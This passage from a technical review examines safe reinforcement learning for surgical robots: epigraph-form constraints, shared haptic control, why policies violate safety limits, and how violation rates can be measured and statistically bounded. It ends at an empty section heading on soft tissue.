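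The multiplier λ determines how strongly a violation changes the policy. After many updates, λ may grow so large that a single violation changes the policy enough to undo much of what it has learned. Zhang, So and colleagues explain that this can cause sudden drops in performance, or training that never settles or settles on a poor policy. A large fixed penalty does not grow, but it makes the policy perform its task worse.

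### How the epigraph form avoids a growing multiplier

The epigraph form replaces the multiplier with a target for the cost of the task. Let *J* be that cost, such as the time taken, and let *v* be the worst violation at any moment of the run. A positive *v* means that the instrument entered the zone, and a negative *v* means that it always kept some distance. The problem is then to find the smallest target *z* for which some policy achieves:

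max( *v*, *J* − *z* ) ≤ 0

The maximum of the two terms is at most zero only if both terms are, so the policy must stay out of the forbidden zone and also meet the cost target *z*. The inner part of training looks for the policy with the lowest maximum for a given *z*, and the outer part looks for the lowest *z* for which that maximum is at most zero.

The table shows three invented policies. The last two columns give the maximum for two possible targets.

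| Policy | Time, *J* | Worst violation, *v* | Maximum if *z* = 6 | Maximum if *z* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the zone | 5 s | 1 mm inside (+1) | 1 | 1 |
| Close detour | 7 s | 0.5 mm clear (−0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| Wide detour | 9 s | 2 mm clear (−2) | 3 | 2 |

No policy meets a target of 6 seconds. The close detour meets a target of 7 seconds, so it is the best safe policy. The straight path fails at any target because its speed cannot compensate for a positive *v*. With a penalty or a multiplier, the straight path could score best if speed had enough weight.

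The target *z* is subtracted from the cost, whereas λ multiplies the violation. A large *z* therefore does not enlarge the policy's adjustments, and training remains stable. The method also scores a run by its worst moment instead of by a total or average over its steps, which suits a limit that must hold at every moment.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, describe a further advantage of the epigraph form, which is that the quantity to learn changes continuously. With a hard limit, the expected cost can jump between neighbouring states, for instance if the robot can still avoid a collision from one but not from the other, and neural networks approximate such jumps badly.

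Wang and colleagues also point out that earlier versions add noise by training with randomly chosen targets, and that the robot has to search for the right *z* at every step of a run, which may be too slow for real-time control. Their version calculates *z* during training so that the finished policy doesn't need it, but they tested it on general simulated tasks rather than surgical ones.

Safe experience reshaping learns the safety boundary from past experience, corrects unsafe actions, and trains the policy on the corrected ones. *Learn From Safe Experience* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that this method had fewer violations than five others, including penalties and a Lagrangian-type method.

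### A surgeon and a policy moving one instrument

Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics*, applied the epigraph form to haptic shared control. In their system, a person and a policy both apply force to the same instrument, which responds to the combined force. The instrument has to follow a straight path, find a way around a forbidden zone and rejoin the path.

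The instrument and the zone exist only in simulation. During training, either a second learned policy or a fixed rule that pulled the instrument along the path like a damped spring stood in for the human partner. The robot's policy receives six numbers: the instrument's distance from the path, its speed in three directions, its distance from the zone and its progress.

The researchers compared the epigraph form with two methods that use penalties. The penalty method in the table is rMAPPO, a version of PPO for several cooperating policies with memory of earlier steps.

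| Zone | Time in collision, penalties | Time in collision, epigraph | Time within 10 mm of the path, penalties | Time within 10 mm of the path, epigraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 0% | 0% | 61% | 3% |
| Cube | 0% | 0% | 38% | 8% |
| Shifted cube, after training on the sphere | 1.1% | 0% | 30% | 3% |
| Non-convex shell | 1.8% | 0% | 80% | 36% |

A sphere and a cube are convex, so a straight line between any two points inside either shape stays inside it. The non-convex zone is a cone-shaped shell with holes, and the planned path crosses two of its walls. This shape is harder to avoid because moving away from one wall can bring the instrument closer to another. Many anatomical structures, such as branching vessels, are also non-convex.

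Penalties prevented collisions with the convex zones the policies had trained on, but failed when the zone was unfamiliar or non-convex. On the shell, the penalty-trained instrument spent about a third of a second of each 20-second run inside the zone. The epigraph policies had no collisions with any zone.

The epigraph policies achieved this by staying much farther away. On the shell, their typical distance from the planned path was 26 mm, compared with 8 mm for rMAPPO. A wide detour does little harm in a simulation with one obstacle and empty space around it, but in a crowded surgical field it could take the instrument into another structure that nobody has marked. How closely the epigraph policy followed the path also depended on its training partner. With the fixed rule instead of the learned partner, it spent 80% of its time near the path around the sphere, more than rMAPPO's 69%.

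MADDPG, the other penalty method, had no collisions with the shell either, but two of its three policies stopped about 25 cm from the goal. None of the methods came within the required 10 mm of the goal, though rMAPPO and the epigraph form exceeded that limit by at most slightly more than a millimetre. Each method had only three policies, each run once, and training times differed, so these results are a weak basis for ranking the methods.

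### What changed with real operators

Two people then replaced the simulated partner and steered around the spherical zone with a handheld device. They did 60 runs, ten with each of six policies. The two penalty-based policies trained with the fixed rule had not touched this zone in simulation, but with real operators the instrument spent about 2% of the time in collision. Neither epigraph policy had a collision, and both completed all ten runs.

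A policy that is safe with a simulated partner can become unsafe when a person pushes differently. Training with a learned partner did not solve this. The rMAPPO policy trained that way completed only seven of ten runs and pushed against the operator almost constantly, so most of their combined effort cancelled out. The epigraph policy trained with the fixed rule was the only one that mostly pushed in the same direction as the operator.

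The results for the epigraph form are encouraging but fall far short of a hard constraint. In the simulation, the operator and the policy can each apply up to 0.04 N along each axis. If the operator pushes towards the zone with full force, the policy can at best cancel the push, and an instrument that is already moving may still drift into the zone. A surgeon may also give way to a wrong push from the policy. The method learns to predict the worst violation averaged over possible runs, and this prediction can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe their collision rates as empirical results, not formal guarantees. The two test participants had also provided the data for calibrating the handheld device, so they were not an independent test group.

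The researchers also state that they have not shown their method to be better than a filter, since they did not compare the two. They regard the approaches as complementary. A filter for shared control would need a model of how the person and the robot act on the instrument together. The epigraph form does not need this model, but a filter can still intervene when a person does something that never came up in training. Zhang and colleagues suggest training a policy to avoid the zone and using a filter to correct its remaining mistakes. Such a policy would probably trigger the filter less often than the policy in *SSP*, which headed into the zone in every unfiltered trial on the physical robot.

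## Why violations occur at difficult geometry and in rare states

A case can be hard for several reasons. The instrument may have too little room, the policy may have rarely encountered the situation in training, or it may not observe the structure it has to avoid. Avoiding one limit may also mean crossing another, or the simulator may model the physics incorrectly. These problems need different remedies. For example, extra training can supply missing examples, but it can't give an instrument more room in a narrow artery. All six tasks offer some evidence on these causes, although few of the experiments were designed to separate them.

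### Less room and less time to correct

One held-out patient in the 2025 guidewire study shows the effect of vessel width. Robertshaw and colleagues list a radius of 5.8 mm for this patient's right internal carotid artery and 0.98 mm for the right middle cerebral artery, which lies further along the same route. The simulated robot can advance the wire at 40 mm/s, and the policy chooses an action about every 0.135 seconds, so the tip can travel about 5.4 mm before the policy can correct its course.

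Suppose the tip starts in the middle of the artery and moves at full speed, at 10 degrees to the artery's axis. It then drifts sideways at 6.9 mm/s.

| | Wide artery (radius 5.8 mm) | Narrow artery (radius 0.98 mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the tip reaches the wall | 0.84 s | 0.14 s |
| Chances to correct before then | 6 | 1 |
| Distance from the wall after one step | 4.9 mm | 0.04 mm |
| Directions that avoid the wall for one step | All | Within about 10 degrees of the axis |

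Halving the speed would widen the safe range in the narrow artery to about 21 degrees, while doubling the delay would shrink it to about 5 degrees. The example treats any contact as a violation, but a real guidewire often slides along the wall harmlessly.

The best-known evidence for this cause comes from Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023), who found in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* that one policy's violations clustered at sharp bends. This is a correlation, and a bend changes both the camera's view and the room to manoeuvre, so either could explain the violations.

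The capsule was also slow to turn. If the published figures are right, it rotates by about one degree per second while moving at 3 mm/s, so it takes about 92 seconds to turn through a right angle and travels 28 cm in that time. It could hardly avoid touching the wall at a bend, whatever action the policy selected. That would explain contact at bends, but not why the policy steered the capsule towards a bright wall.

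The 2025 guidewire results are evidence that narrow arteries alone do not explain the violations. The middle cerebral arteries of the two held-out patients had an average radius of 0.93 mm, compared with 1.37 mm in the training patients. The best policy still succeeded in 96% of episodes, with the same mean force as a policy trained and tested on a single anatomy. However, the held-out carotid arteries were straighter than most of the training ones, and random scaling during training had probably already exposed the policy to narrow arteries.

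Winding anatomy can also make the reward misleading. If the reward depends on the straight-line distance to the target, correct movement lowers the reward wherever the artery doubles back. Yang and colleagues write that misleading signals in winding vessels make policies oscillate or settle on a poor solution. Robertshaw and colleagues measure the distance along the artery's centreline, which avoids this problem.

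### Too few examples to learn from

In the world-model study, Robertshaw and colleagues trained each model for 10 million steps, in episodes of up to 200 steps. If every episode ran to its full length, a state that comes up once in 10,000 episodes would appear five times:

10,000,000 ÷ 200 = 50,000 episodes

50,000 ÷ 10,000 = 5 encounters

If each encounter lasts ten steps, the policy gets 50 steps of relevant experience out of 10 million. The published results for the world model show its performance after 0.5 million steps, or about 2,500 full-length episodes. By then, the expected number of encounters is 0.25, and there is a 78% chance that the state has never appeared. In the colon study, rewards were high after about 400 episodes, by which point such a state would have had a 4% chance of appearing.

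More episodes do not help if it is the anatomy that is rare. All the training episodes in the world-model study took place in ten patients' arteries, nine with a type I aortic arch and one with the more difficult type II. In the 61-patient study, nine patients had a type II or III arch. A developer who picked ten patients at random from a similar population would have about a 20% chance of picking none with a difficult arch:

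(52/61)¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

The direct evidence that rarity causes violations is weaker than the arithmetical argument for it. In the colon study, policies may have broken the rule about turning upwards because the relevant views were rare in training, but this is only a conjecture.

### Hard anatomies and unfamiliar ones

*Safe Deep RL for Intraoperative Planning of Pedicle Screw Placement* (Ao, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2023), the spinal drilling group's first study, lets us compare difficulty with unfamiliarity. It tested two policies on each of five digital patients, one trained on that patient and the other on the remaining four. The table gives the share of 200 planned paths that were safe without the safety filter.

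| Digital patient | Policy trained on the same patient | Policy trained on the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Glenn | 100% | 79.5% |
| Fats | 99.5% | 24.5% |
| Jeduk | 96% | 92% |
| Duke | 89% | 71.5% |
| Ella | 37.5% | 27% |

The patient Fats, whom the researchers call an outlier, was unfamiliar rather than difficult. A policy trained on Fats almost always planned a safe path for this patient, while one trained without Fats did so in only a quarter of cases. The patient Ella was difficult even for a policy trained only on Ella.

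The researchers do not draw this distinction, and they seem to have trained only one policy for each number in the table, so a poor training run could explain Ella's result. Ella's anatomy also may not have been unusually tight. Without the filter, the policy drilled to an average depth of 51.7 mm, deeper than the 48.2 mm in the experts' plans, which suggests that it often failed to stop in time. With the filter, all 200 paths were safe, at an average depth of 45.2 mm.

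Common situations can be hard in other tasks too. The colon capsule had to pass the same bends in every successful episode. The world model trained on five tasks throughout, including steering into the left common carotid artery, but it succeeded at that task in only 38% of attempts on held-out anatomies. Many policies in the 61-patient study failed in the only arteries they had trained on.

### Dangers that the policy does not observe

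The guidewire policies do not observe the artery walls. When the target's position does not make clear which branch leads to it, a policy has to probe the branches, so some wrong turns are part of how it navigates. Robertshaw and colleagues suggest comparing such a policy with one that receives the whole image, which would help show how many of these turns are avoidable.

Ao and colleagues think their policies did worse on new patients partly because the rear surface of a vertebra doesn't show the shape of the hidden bone. This is plausible but untested. The policies trained on Glenn and Fats had the same incomplete view and planned safe paths almost every time, so hidden bone need not be dangerous if the patient is familiar. The simulator calculates rewards from the complete bone, so a network can learn what lies behind a surface it was trained on.

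The forbidden-zone tests on the da Vinci Research Kit provide the clearest experimental support, because the policy kept entering the zone until a filter was given the zone's position. But information alone isn't enough to prevent violations. The kidney policy received the coordinates of its instrument tip and trained with fixed workspace limits, but it still ranked a forbidden move highest in part of the input range on the spine's side.

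### When avoiding one limit leads across another

In a narrow passage, limits conflict because moving away from one wall means moving towards the opposite one. Evidence for conflicts elsewhere is mixed. The apparent trade-off between boundaries in the kidney study comes from a controlled comparison, but with only one policy of each kind. The apparent trade-off between turns in the colon study is only a correlation.

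The most direct observation comes from the ultrasound robot that often exceeded its force limit after stopping abruptly at its maximum tilt, although it had no learned policy.

In the kidney study, however, the policy trained with penalties for every limit had a violation rate of zero for nine of the 11 limits, so the limits were mostly compatible. Reducing force can also help with the task. Robertshaw and colleagues suggest that the force penalty may have shortened successful guidewire runs by discouraging the policy from pushing when the tip was stuck.

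### When the simulator gets the physics wrong

Robertshaw and colleagues suspect that the guidewire policies failed in the phantom's left common carotid artery because of differences in friction and instruments, even though the policies had trained on that anatomy. They did not test this explanation. But on another task, between the left common and left internal carotid arteries, the world model's success rose from 38% on held-out anatomies in simulation to five out of five in the phantom. The familiar anatomy probably mattered more there than any errors in the simulated physics.

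These are success rates, and a failed run may be harmless. The gap between simulation and reality had more worrying effects in a surgical cutting study by Thananjeyan and colleagues, described in *Adaptive Control of the Redundant Axis of a Surgical Robot* (Renedo-Alonso, Sánchez-Margallo and colleagues, 2026). Their policy learned to stretch and cut soft tissue in a simulator, but the real robot running it occasionally became entangled or deformed the tissue in unwanted ways.

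A faulty simulator cannot explain the violations in the scoliosis study, because the policy trained on a physical robot and phantom.

The usual remedy is to vary the simulation. The world-model study randomly resized the simulated arteries and rotated them by up to 30 degrees. In the phantom, an SAC policy trained this way reached the right common carotid artery in two of five attempts, compared with one of five for a policy trained without the variation. Five attempts per policy are too few to tell whether the variation helped. Resizing and rotation also change only the arteries' geometry, not friction.

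### Finding hard cases and practising them

If a state is rare, a developer can start training episodes in it instead of waiting for it to come up. Collecting 100 examples of a state that occurs once in 10,000 episodes would take about a million episodes, or 200 million steps if every episode ran to full length. In the world-model study, SAC took 75 hours to complete 4.5 million steps, so 200 million would take about 140 days at that pace. If episodes started in the rare state, 100 would be enough, but the developer has to know that the state exists and be able to simulate it.

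Another approach is to reuse rare examples more often. Renedo-Alonso and colleagues describe a needle-puncture policy by Leng and colleagues that used prioritised experience replay, which trains more often on the stored steps from which the network can learn most. This was intended to focus training on critical events while the target organ moved with the patient's breathing. Replay lets the policy learn more from five encounters with a rare state, but it does not add new examples.

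Training on difficult anatomy does not by itself eliminate violations. Corsi and colleagues trained all their policies on the hardest of their four colon models. Of the 600 policies they verified, only three satisfied every safety constraint. There was no matching group trained on an easier colon, so we can't tell whether training on the hardest model helped.

Searching for failures can reveal rare states that nobody thought to simulate. For example, the colon verifier could find a forbidden turn in a view the capsule had never encountered. But it can find only violations of rules someone has written down, and some of the images it finds may never occur in a real colon. Corsi and colleagues used the results to discard policies rather than retrain them.

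*EndoRSI* went further by using failures on a physical robot to train the next version. Later versions succeeded more often and had no emergency stops. This is the most encouraging medical result for this kind of remedy, although other changes may have contributed to the improvement. The method required the robot to fail first, which is acceptable in a phantom but not in a patient.

### Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

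A robot can also be cautious whenever it meets something unlike its training data. In an early test on a da Vinci robot, Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2018), in *Constraint Estimation and Derivative-Free Recovery for Robot Learning from Demonstrations*, trained a policy to imitate more than 50 demonstrations of following a line on gauze, then moved the gauze unpredictably as the robot followed the line. The software estimated which states the demonstrations covered. Near the edge of that region, the robot made a small random movement and reversed direction if the new state was not more familiar.

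Collisions, which the researchers defined as straying more than 4 mm from the line, fell from 76% to 12% of runs. Completed runs rose from 24% to 52%. In the remaining 36%, the robot halted without a collision. In a simulated pushing task, the same method reduced collisions by 83% but completed 35% fewer runs.

Lee and colleagues had to avoid treating every rare state as dangerous. The starting position, for example, occurs only once per run, so software that discards the least common states might discard it. They therefore estimated a separate region of familiar states for each time step. Their safety proof requires the robot to come to rest after every step and the familiar region to contain no unsafe states. A procedure on a breathing patient would not meet the first condition. The researchers also expect the method to work poorly with camera images, which have far more dimensions than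 a list of positions.

The 2023 drilling filter applied the same principle, using disagreement between five small networks to measure uncertainty and moving the drill backwards if the clearance might be too small. On new patients, the average share of unsafe paths fell from 41% to 5%, but the drill reached only about two-thirds of the depth experts had planned. For Fats, every path became safe, but the drill reached less than half of the planned depth.

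In *SonoGym*, the filter's benefit in new patients was much smaller. The two studies count different things, but the smaller benefit could also come from the input. The 2023 filter received a noisy version of the bone's surface, while the newer one worked from ultrasound images. If a network misreads an unfamiliar image but its estimated uncertainty is low, a filter that relies on uncertainty won't intervene.

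Disagreement between networks can also come too late. In the test with the dropped needle, the warning came 22 steps after the drop. Disagreement is only a statistical warning sign, although Shahid and colleagues write that the suturing system that hands control back to the surgeon under uncertainty has formal safety guarantees in unfamiliar situations.

### General algorithms for near-zero violation

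Several recent algorithms aim to bring violations close to zero during training. Their developers tested them on simulated robots outside medicine, so the results provide little evidence about surgical accident rates. The results do indicate roughly how well general methods handle a hard constraint under good conditions, with unlimited practice and no real tissue.

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) presents a method for a cost budget of zero. Each training update must achieve at least a set fraction, here 75%, of the cost reduction the algorithm estimates is possible in one small step. The rest of the update can improve the reward. The older constrained policy optimisation (CPO) method ignores the reward whenever it finds no nearby policy within the budget. With a budget of zero, this can leave a robot that is fairly safe but useless.

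In the tests, simulated robots had to reach goals, push objects or circle an area while avoiding hazards. Each figure is an average over five training runs of 20 million steps.

| Task | Violation-free episodes, SB-TRPO | Average reward, SB-TRPO | Violation-free episodes, CPO | Average reward, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (car) | 99% | 7.5 | 99% | 0.96 |
| Push (point robot) | 79% | 0.43 | 77% | −1.6 |
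| Push (car) | 71% | 0.53 | 93% | −1.4 |
| Goal (point robot) | 68% | 2.4 | 86% | −1.5 |
| Goal (car) | 66% | 2.1 | 82% | −0.89 |

SB-TRPO performs the tasks much better, but between a fifth and a third of its episodes on the four harder tasks contain a violation. None of the other ten methods came close to perfect safety on these tasks either. The proof that violations fall to zero applies to an idealised version of the algorithm and assumes that the number of states is finite and that a violation-free policy exists.

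Wagner and colleagues suspect that sparse cost information and noisy estimates cause part of the remaining problem. The effect would be severe for a state that occurs once in 10,000 episodes. Their algorithm collects 20,000 steps for each update, or 100 full-length guidewire episodes. About 99% of these batches would contain no example of the rare state, so those updates would have no data from it with which to make the policy safer there. The researchers recommend combining their method with safeguards that act while the robot is in use.

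*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead takes the worst cost in each run and limits its average plus *k* times its variance. Suppose that *k* is 2, the limit is 1.5 N, and the peak force is 0.5 N in most runs but 3 N in one run out of ten. The average is 0.75 N, which is below the limit, but adding twice the variance gives 1.88, so the policy fails. If the peak reaches 3 N in only one run out of 10,000, the same calculation gives 0.50, and the policy passes unless *k* is raised to about 1,600.

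*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which each violation reduces the value of all later rewards. If each violation halves that value, a robot that reaches its target after two violations earns a quarter of the usual reward. On a simulated human body with 90 muscles, the method produced its most realistic walking after 21 million training steps, compared with 90 million for a specialised method.

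Milosevic and colleagues state that their method gives no hard guarantee for individual actions. The method also limits how much a disaster can lower a policy's average reward, because the value of later rewards cannot fall below zero. If every episode is worth about the same, a fatal error in one of 10,000 episodes lowers the average by at most 0.01%, and slightly faster routes in the other 9,999 could offset that loss.

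## What a reported violation rate shows

A policy that makes a dangerous error in one of every 10,000 episodes would probably show no errors in most of the tests described so far. Even in the kidney study's 1,000 simulated episodes, there would be a 90% chance of seeing none. How much a reported rate reveals depends on what the researchers count and how many independent runs and patients they test.

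### What each measure counts

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses | Where researchers used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations per step | Share of steps or positions that break a constraint | Whether they fall in one run or many | Spinal drilling (*SonoGym*), shared control |
| Episode violation rate | Share of runs with at least one violation | Length and severity | Forbidden zones (*SSP*) |
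| Accumulated cost | Total cost of a run, averaged over runs | A few very bad runs among many good ones | Colon capsule |
| Mean force | Average force over time | Brief, hard pushes | Guidewires |
| Peak force | Highest force in a run | Duration and contact area, and the worst run if researchers average the peaks | Guidewires, ultrasound |
| Smallest clearance | Closest approach to a forbidden zone | Force, and errors in the measured position | Forbidden zones (*SSP*) |
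| Interventions | How often a filter or person overrides the policy | Violations that the filter or person doesn't notice | Emergency stops in *EndoRSI* |
| Input-space violation rate | Unsafe share of an input range, by volume | How often those inputs occur | Kidney operation |
| Proof | Whether any input in a range breaks a rule | Everything the rule leaves out, such as how tissue moves | Three colon policies |

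Accumulated cost and episode violation rate are easy to confuse. Suppose one policy breaks a limit for a single step in every episode, and another breaks it for 100 steps in one episode out of 100. Both average one violating step per episode, but their episode violation rates are 100% and 1%.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues prove in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that if each violating step costs 1, the share of episodes with a violation cannot exceed the average cost per episode. An average cost of 0.01 therefore guarantees a violation rate of at most 1%. Typical cost budgets are far too large for this bound to help. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated tasks for comparing safe learning methods, counts a policy as safe if its average cost over 128 episodes is below 25. On tasks where each violating step costs 1, a policy could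 violate the constraint on 24 steps of every episode and still count as safe.

Accumulated cost can be easier to train on than the probability of a violation. When Mestres and colleagues tried to limit that probability directly, learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal was too sparse. They trained humanoid robots on a smoothed cost per step instead, but still reported the share of episodes with a violation.

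### The same runs by mean and peak force

The table shows invented forces from four guidewire runs, with eight readings per run and a limit of 1.5 N.

| Run | Force readings (N) | Mean | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.25 N | 0.3 N |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.60 N | 0.7 N |
| C | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 1.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.30 N | 1.8 N |
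| D | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 N | 0.5 N |

The mean force over all the runs is 0.39 N, about a quarter of the limit. Run C has the second-lowest mean force, yet it is the only run that exceeds the limit. The average of the four peaks, 0.83 N, is also below the limit. The violation shows up only in the highest peak (1.8 N), the share of violating readings (1 in 32) and the episode violation rate (1 in 4).

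A single reading determines whether a run counts as a violation here, so the result also depends on how often the software stores readings. If it had stored only every second one, it could have missed the push in run C.

### When a test finds no violations

If the true violation rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

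*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Runs without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

For tests that do find failures, *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, an exact version of the same calculation. One violation in 250 runs raises the upper bound from 1.2% to 1.9%. The procedure counts an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget, so a policy can't earn a good score by giving up early. A surgical study would also need to report the two kinds of failure separately, because a combined count doesn't distinguish a harmless stop from a perforation.

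Showing that violations occur in fewer than one in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without any:

log(0.05) ÷ log(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

If one violation turns up, the test needs about 47,400 runs to support the same bound. Tests of this size are feasible in simulation. At 200 steps each, 30,000 guidewire runs take 6 million steps, or about 100 hours at the speed SAC trained in the world-model study. That many runs would be impractical with a physical robot and an X-ray machine.

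All these bounds assume independent runs, so GS and colleagues reset their simulator to a new random state before every episode. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that trials on physical robots may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously.

### Why more runs do not replace more patients

The 250 simulated episodes of the world-model study took place in the arteries of only five held-out patients. If a test of this size found no violations, the bound of 1.2% would apply to further runs in the same five patients. The bound on the share of patients in whom the policy causes violations would be 45%, because the sample size for that share is five.

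For example, suppose one patient in ten has an artery in which the policy always presses too hard. The chance that a random sample of five patients includes no such patient is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Running the policy 5,000 times per patient instead of 50 would not change that chance.

The 61-patient guidewire study makes it possible to estimate how much repeated runs add. Wu and colleagues split the variation in navigation time that their model left unexplained into a part between patients (a variance of 1,189) and a part between runs in the same patient (518). The first part is 70% of the total. A standard formula then converts *n* runs, with *m* runs per patient, into an equivalent number of independent runs:

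*n* ÷ (1 + 0.7 × (*m* − 1))

| Patients | Runs per patient | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 250 | 7 |
| 25 | 10 | 250 | 34 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 66 |
| 250 | 1 | 250 | 250 |

These figures are only a rough guide because they describe navigation time, and the share could be quite different for violations. Each patient also had a separately trained policy, so some of the variation between patients may come from chance differences in training. The published table gives identical variances for the left and right sides, which could be a copying error.

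Repeated runs are still useful for finding violations that occur only occasionally in a given patient. But the number of available scans limits what a simulation can establish. Wu and colleagues describe their dataset, which covers 61 patients, as the largest set of real patients' arteries used for autonomous navigation. Even if a policy caused no violations in any of them, it could still cause violations in up to 4.8% of patients.

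### Estimating rare failures with importance sampling

Importance sampling needs fewer runs because the tester makes rare situations common and then corrects for this. Each run receives a weight:

*w* = *P* ÷ *q*

Here *P* is the probability of the situation in ordinary use and *q* is its probability in the test. The estimated violation rate is the sum of the weights of the runs with a violation, divided by the total number of runs.

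Suppose that a hidden side branch comes up in one of 10,000 procedures, and the tester includes it in half of 1,000 simulated runs. Each run with the branch has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, and each run without it has a weight of 0.9999 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 2. If the policy strikes the branch in 200 of its 500 runs and commits no other violation, the estimate is:

200 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00004, or one in 25,000

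Ordinary sampling would need about 25,000 runs on average to produce one such violation. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) explains that the number of ordinary runs needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure probability.

The estimate is also fragile. A single violation in the 500 runs without the branch would add 2 ÷ 1,000 and raise the estimate to about one in 490. Even if those runs contain no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate in ordinary procedures is 0.6%, far above one in 25,000. The method measures the danger of the branch efficiently, but it gives little evidence about dangers that nobody thought to make more frequent in the runs.

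The correction also works only if every situation that can occur in practice has some chance of appearing in the test. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, ensure this when they choose difficult scenarios for walking and grasping robots. Their software mostly picks scenarios that a small network scores as high-risk, but it picks a fixed share at random from the whole set. If all scenarios are equally likely in practice and the random share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10.

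A run's weight can still become very large if the tester changes the conditions at every step, because it is the product of the weights of the steps. If *P* exceeds *q* by 5% at each of 200 steps, the run's weight is about 17,000, and one such run could dominate the estimate.

Many methods search for the dangerous region automatically. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling* notes that estimates become less stable when failures lie in several separate regions, as they might in an artery with both a sharp bend and a hidden branch. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose guarantees hold for a finite number of samples.

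Uncertainty in *P* carries over to the estimated violation rate. In the 61-patient study, nine patients had a difficult aortic arch, which is compatible with a true share of about 7% to 26%. The contribution of these arches to the estimate would be uncertain by the same factor of almost four.

### Statistical verification

Statistical verification makes the zero-violation calculation part of training. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) applies it to a cart that balances a pole and to a small drone. The method tests a trained policy on random starting states and disturbances from a defined region. If the policy breaks no constraint, its violation rate in that region is at most 1%, with 99% confidence. By the formula above, this takes 459 runs without a violation.

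If a run breaks a constraint, the software adds that scenario to the training set, retrains the policy and restarts the test. Once a policy passes, the software enlarges the region. For the cart, the final region was 6.14 times as large as the one a purely mathematical method could certify. For the drone, it was 224 times as large.

The researchers trained these policies with an evolution strategy, which tries random changes to the network's weights and shifts the weights towards the changes that perform better. They compared these policies with ones trained using several versions of SAC, the reinforcement learning algorithm from the guidewire studies. The table shows the share of scenarios with a violation in the original, smaller region.

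| Training method | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy with verification | 0% | 0% |
| SAC | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| SAC with Lagrangian constraint | 2.6% | 47.6% |
| SAC correcting a fixed controller | 5.0% | 14.6% |

The Lagrangian constraint reduced violations for the cart but was associated with far more violations for the drone. All the SAC versions earned similar rewards by the end of training, so the rewards did not reflect these differences.

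A policy's certificate covers only the simulator and region in which the policy passed verification. Policies from the first stage of training had also passed, in the smaller region, but neither of the two drone policies completed its course in a more detailed simulator. The final policies worked on the physical cart and drone, even with a fan blowing at them, but those tests measured speed and accuracy and did not count violations.

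Repeated testing also weakens the stated confidence. A policy with a true violation rate of 1% has a 1% chance of passing by luck. Among 50 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 39%. A developer could avoid this problem by testing the finished policy once more on new scenarios.

### Reachability verification

Reachability verification calculates the range of actions a policy could choose if its measurements were slightly wrong. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a wheeled robot that drives between obstacles. For each state along the robot's path, the software lets every input vary by up to 0.01 and computes guaranteed limits on the resulting speed and turning rate. It then simulates one control step for each of the nine combinations of lowest, middle and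 highest speed and turning rate. The state counts as safe if none leads to a collision.

The resulting safety rate covers only states that the robot visits, unlike the input-space violation rate. The VIA policy in the table was trained with a limit on the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes.

| Policy | Average cost | Runs with a collision | States that count as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 (no safety constraint) | Not reported | 15.0% | 98.4% |
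| SAC-Lagrangian (limits average cost) | 3.52 | 36.0% | 94.3% |
| RCPO (penalises average cost) | 1.17 | 4.0% | 97.4% |
| VIA (limits cost of worst episodes) | 1.52 | 1.7% | 99.1% |

RCPO had the lowest average cost but a lower safety rate than VIA, and the researchers conclude that average cost alone is not enough to judge safety. The safety rate alone also seems insufficient, because in the same table TD3 had a higher safety rate than RCPO but collided almost four times as often.

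In a later test of 500 trials on a physical robot, VIA collided in 8.0% of runs, up from 1.7% in simulation, while its safety rate stayed at 99%. A collision involves only a few of the states in a run, so 91% of states counted as safe even in the physical runs that ended in a collision. The check also assumes that the robot moves exactly as commanded, but the physical robot had delays. He, Huang and colleagues say the method is not a formal proof of safety for the whole system.

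The policy's size is another restriction. The researchers chose 26 inputs and narrow hidden layers to make verification feasible, but each state still takes 2.5 seconds to check.

### What soft tissue would require

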